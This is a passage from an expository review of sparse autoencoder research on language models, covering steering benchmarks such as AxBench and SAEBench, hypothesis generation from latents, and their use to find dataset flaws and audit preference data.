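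The early part of this pattern may be specific to Gemma. A latent gets a high input score only if the tokens that activate it also appear in its list of output tokens. This is more likely in Gemma 2, which uses the same token vectors for input and output. An early Llama latent might detect a word perfectly and still have a low input score.

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained a latent's listed tokens. Removing latents at random had no such effect. But the output score also measures whether a latent promotes its listed tokens, so filtering by it was almost certain to produce some improvement.

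AxBench provides a more independent test. The table gives steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, as Arad and colleagues measured without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

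Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to Wu and colleagues' reported scores. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from differences between the two groups' runs, possibly in the instructions or the grading.

Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the latents' average score. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent, so removing a latent removes its concept from that average. The other methods' scores still cover all the concepts, including those for which the latents did badly. A fair comparison would score every method on only the remaining concepts.

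The effect of depth on steering is also uncertain. Without filtering, Arad and colleagues got better results at the later layer, as their theory predicts, but Wu and colleagues got slightly better results at the earlier layer in both models.

More recent work supports the idea that steering depends on how latents are selected. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that latents can come close to LoRA's performance on AxBench if researchers choose and label them with a supervised procedure, and that successful steering may not need very sparse autoencoders. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it. It finds that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests combining latents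 that feature splitting has separated.

These results suggest that the original AxBench scores underrated latents, but they don't show that latents are the best choice for steering towards a known concept. LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and a supervised procedure gives up one of the main advantages of autoencoders, finding directions without labelled examples.

### Better reconstruction and practical performance

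If latents do poorly because the autoencoders are inaccurate, more accurate autoencoders might do better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* whether improvements in sparsity and accuracy carry over to other tasks. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The autoencoders had from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

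SAEBench has eight measures. Four of them are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and absorption. The others test whether changing a few latents has only the intended effect:

- RAVEL tests whether an edit can make the model believe that Paris is in Japan while it still knows that people there speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal is based on the experiment with professors and nurses.
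- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one category and checks that probes for other categories still work.
- The unlearning test tries to remove knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge.

The autoencoders with the best reconstructions often did worse on these tests. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka recovered among the least. But Matryoshka came first on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200. Gated autoencoders recovered more loss than a design called p-annealing but had more absorption. The old ReLU design had the worst reconstructions, but its widest dictionaries gave the best results of any design when a probe could use only one latent and L0 was above 200.

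Widening the dictionary generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but for most designs it worsened absorption and made it harder to eliminate a spurious correlation by removing a fixed number of latents. Matryoshka was the main exception. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting is the cause, because a concept spread over more latents is harder to remove. Changing the number of removed latents didn't eliminate the pattern, so the fact that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary doesn't fully explain it.

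No single L0 was best on every evaluation. Sparser autoencoders were often easier to interpret, but scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better at L0 values above 400. The researchers recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and demographics less clearly.

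SAEBench mainly ranks autoencoders against one another, but Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat all of them on several of the tasks. In sparse probing, every autoencoder clearly beat a probe restricted to single entries of the residual stream, though that baseline is much weaker than a probe on the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders from SAEBench to compare eight designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

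### Finding concepts nobody specified

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks test autoencoders on the wrong kind of problem. Probing and steering start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. An autoencoder has only the information in the activation, so a probe trained on that activation is hard to beat. But a probe for sarcasm can't reveal that the important concept was something else. An autoencoder produces a long list of possible concepts that researchers can search for the ones that matter.

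Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text, such as why some headlines get more clicks. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them, which gives hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

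False or missing activations matter less when researchers use latents to generate hypotheses than when they use them for probing, because they can test a hypothesis without the latent. For example, they can test a hypothesis about protests by labeling the headlines directly. But this only catches wrong hypotheses, not missing ones. A concept with no latent won't produce a hypothesis, and a dictionary trained from a different random seed might produce different hypotheses.

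The headline experiments are also limited evidence about interpreting language models. They show that latents can describe patterns in a collection of text, but latents can do this without matching anything a model uses in its computation. Movva led the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A second example does concern a model's computation. Jack Lindsey and others (2025) studied how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Using a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, they found that units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Intervening on the model supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues don't cite a comparison with simpler methods for this case, so it is stronger evidence that such units can reveal a mechanism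 than that other methods could not.

Kantamneni and colleagues did make such a comparison when they looked for unknown flaws in two datasets. In one, a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written examples more often ended with a period, and the human ones with a space. In the other, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent fired on many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. The combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

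The researchers first found both flaws through latents, but logistic regression could reveal them too. When run on other text, the classifier for AI writing responded most strongly to punctuation, and the one for grammar flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. This weakens the claim that discovering unknown concepts requires an autoencoder. However, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, though about equally accurate overall. A classifier also gives only one direction per task, whereas an autoencoder can separate several independent patterns, many of which already have public labels.

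### Priorities and uses after the negative results

According to Peng and colleagues, the negative results on probing and steering led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to lower the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders. In its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind still recommended the residual-stream autoencoders for steering and for finding features connected to a model's behaviour, and transcoders for tracing circuits. The change in priorities concerns how one team spends its time, so it is weaker evidence about the method than the experiments are.

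Researchers have also used latents to audit models and their training data. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human preference data that developers use to train chat models. The study looked for latents that predicted which of two responses people preferred, and found that toxic responses often won and responses emphasizing environmental sustainability tended to lose. Another study compared two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". In both cases, researchers could check the text directly for the difference that the latents suggested.

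Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used latents to identify misaligned features in a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. They call this and similar results promising, but point out that each study examines one example in detail and that the baselines vary in rigour.
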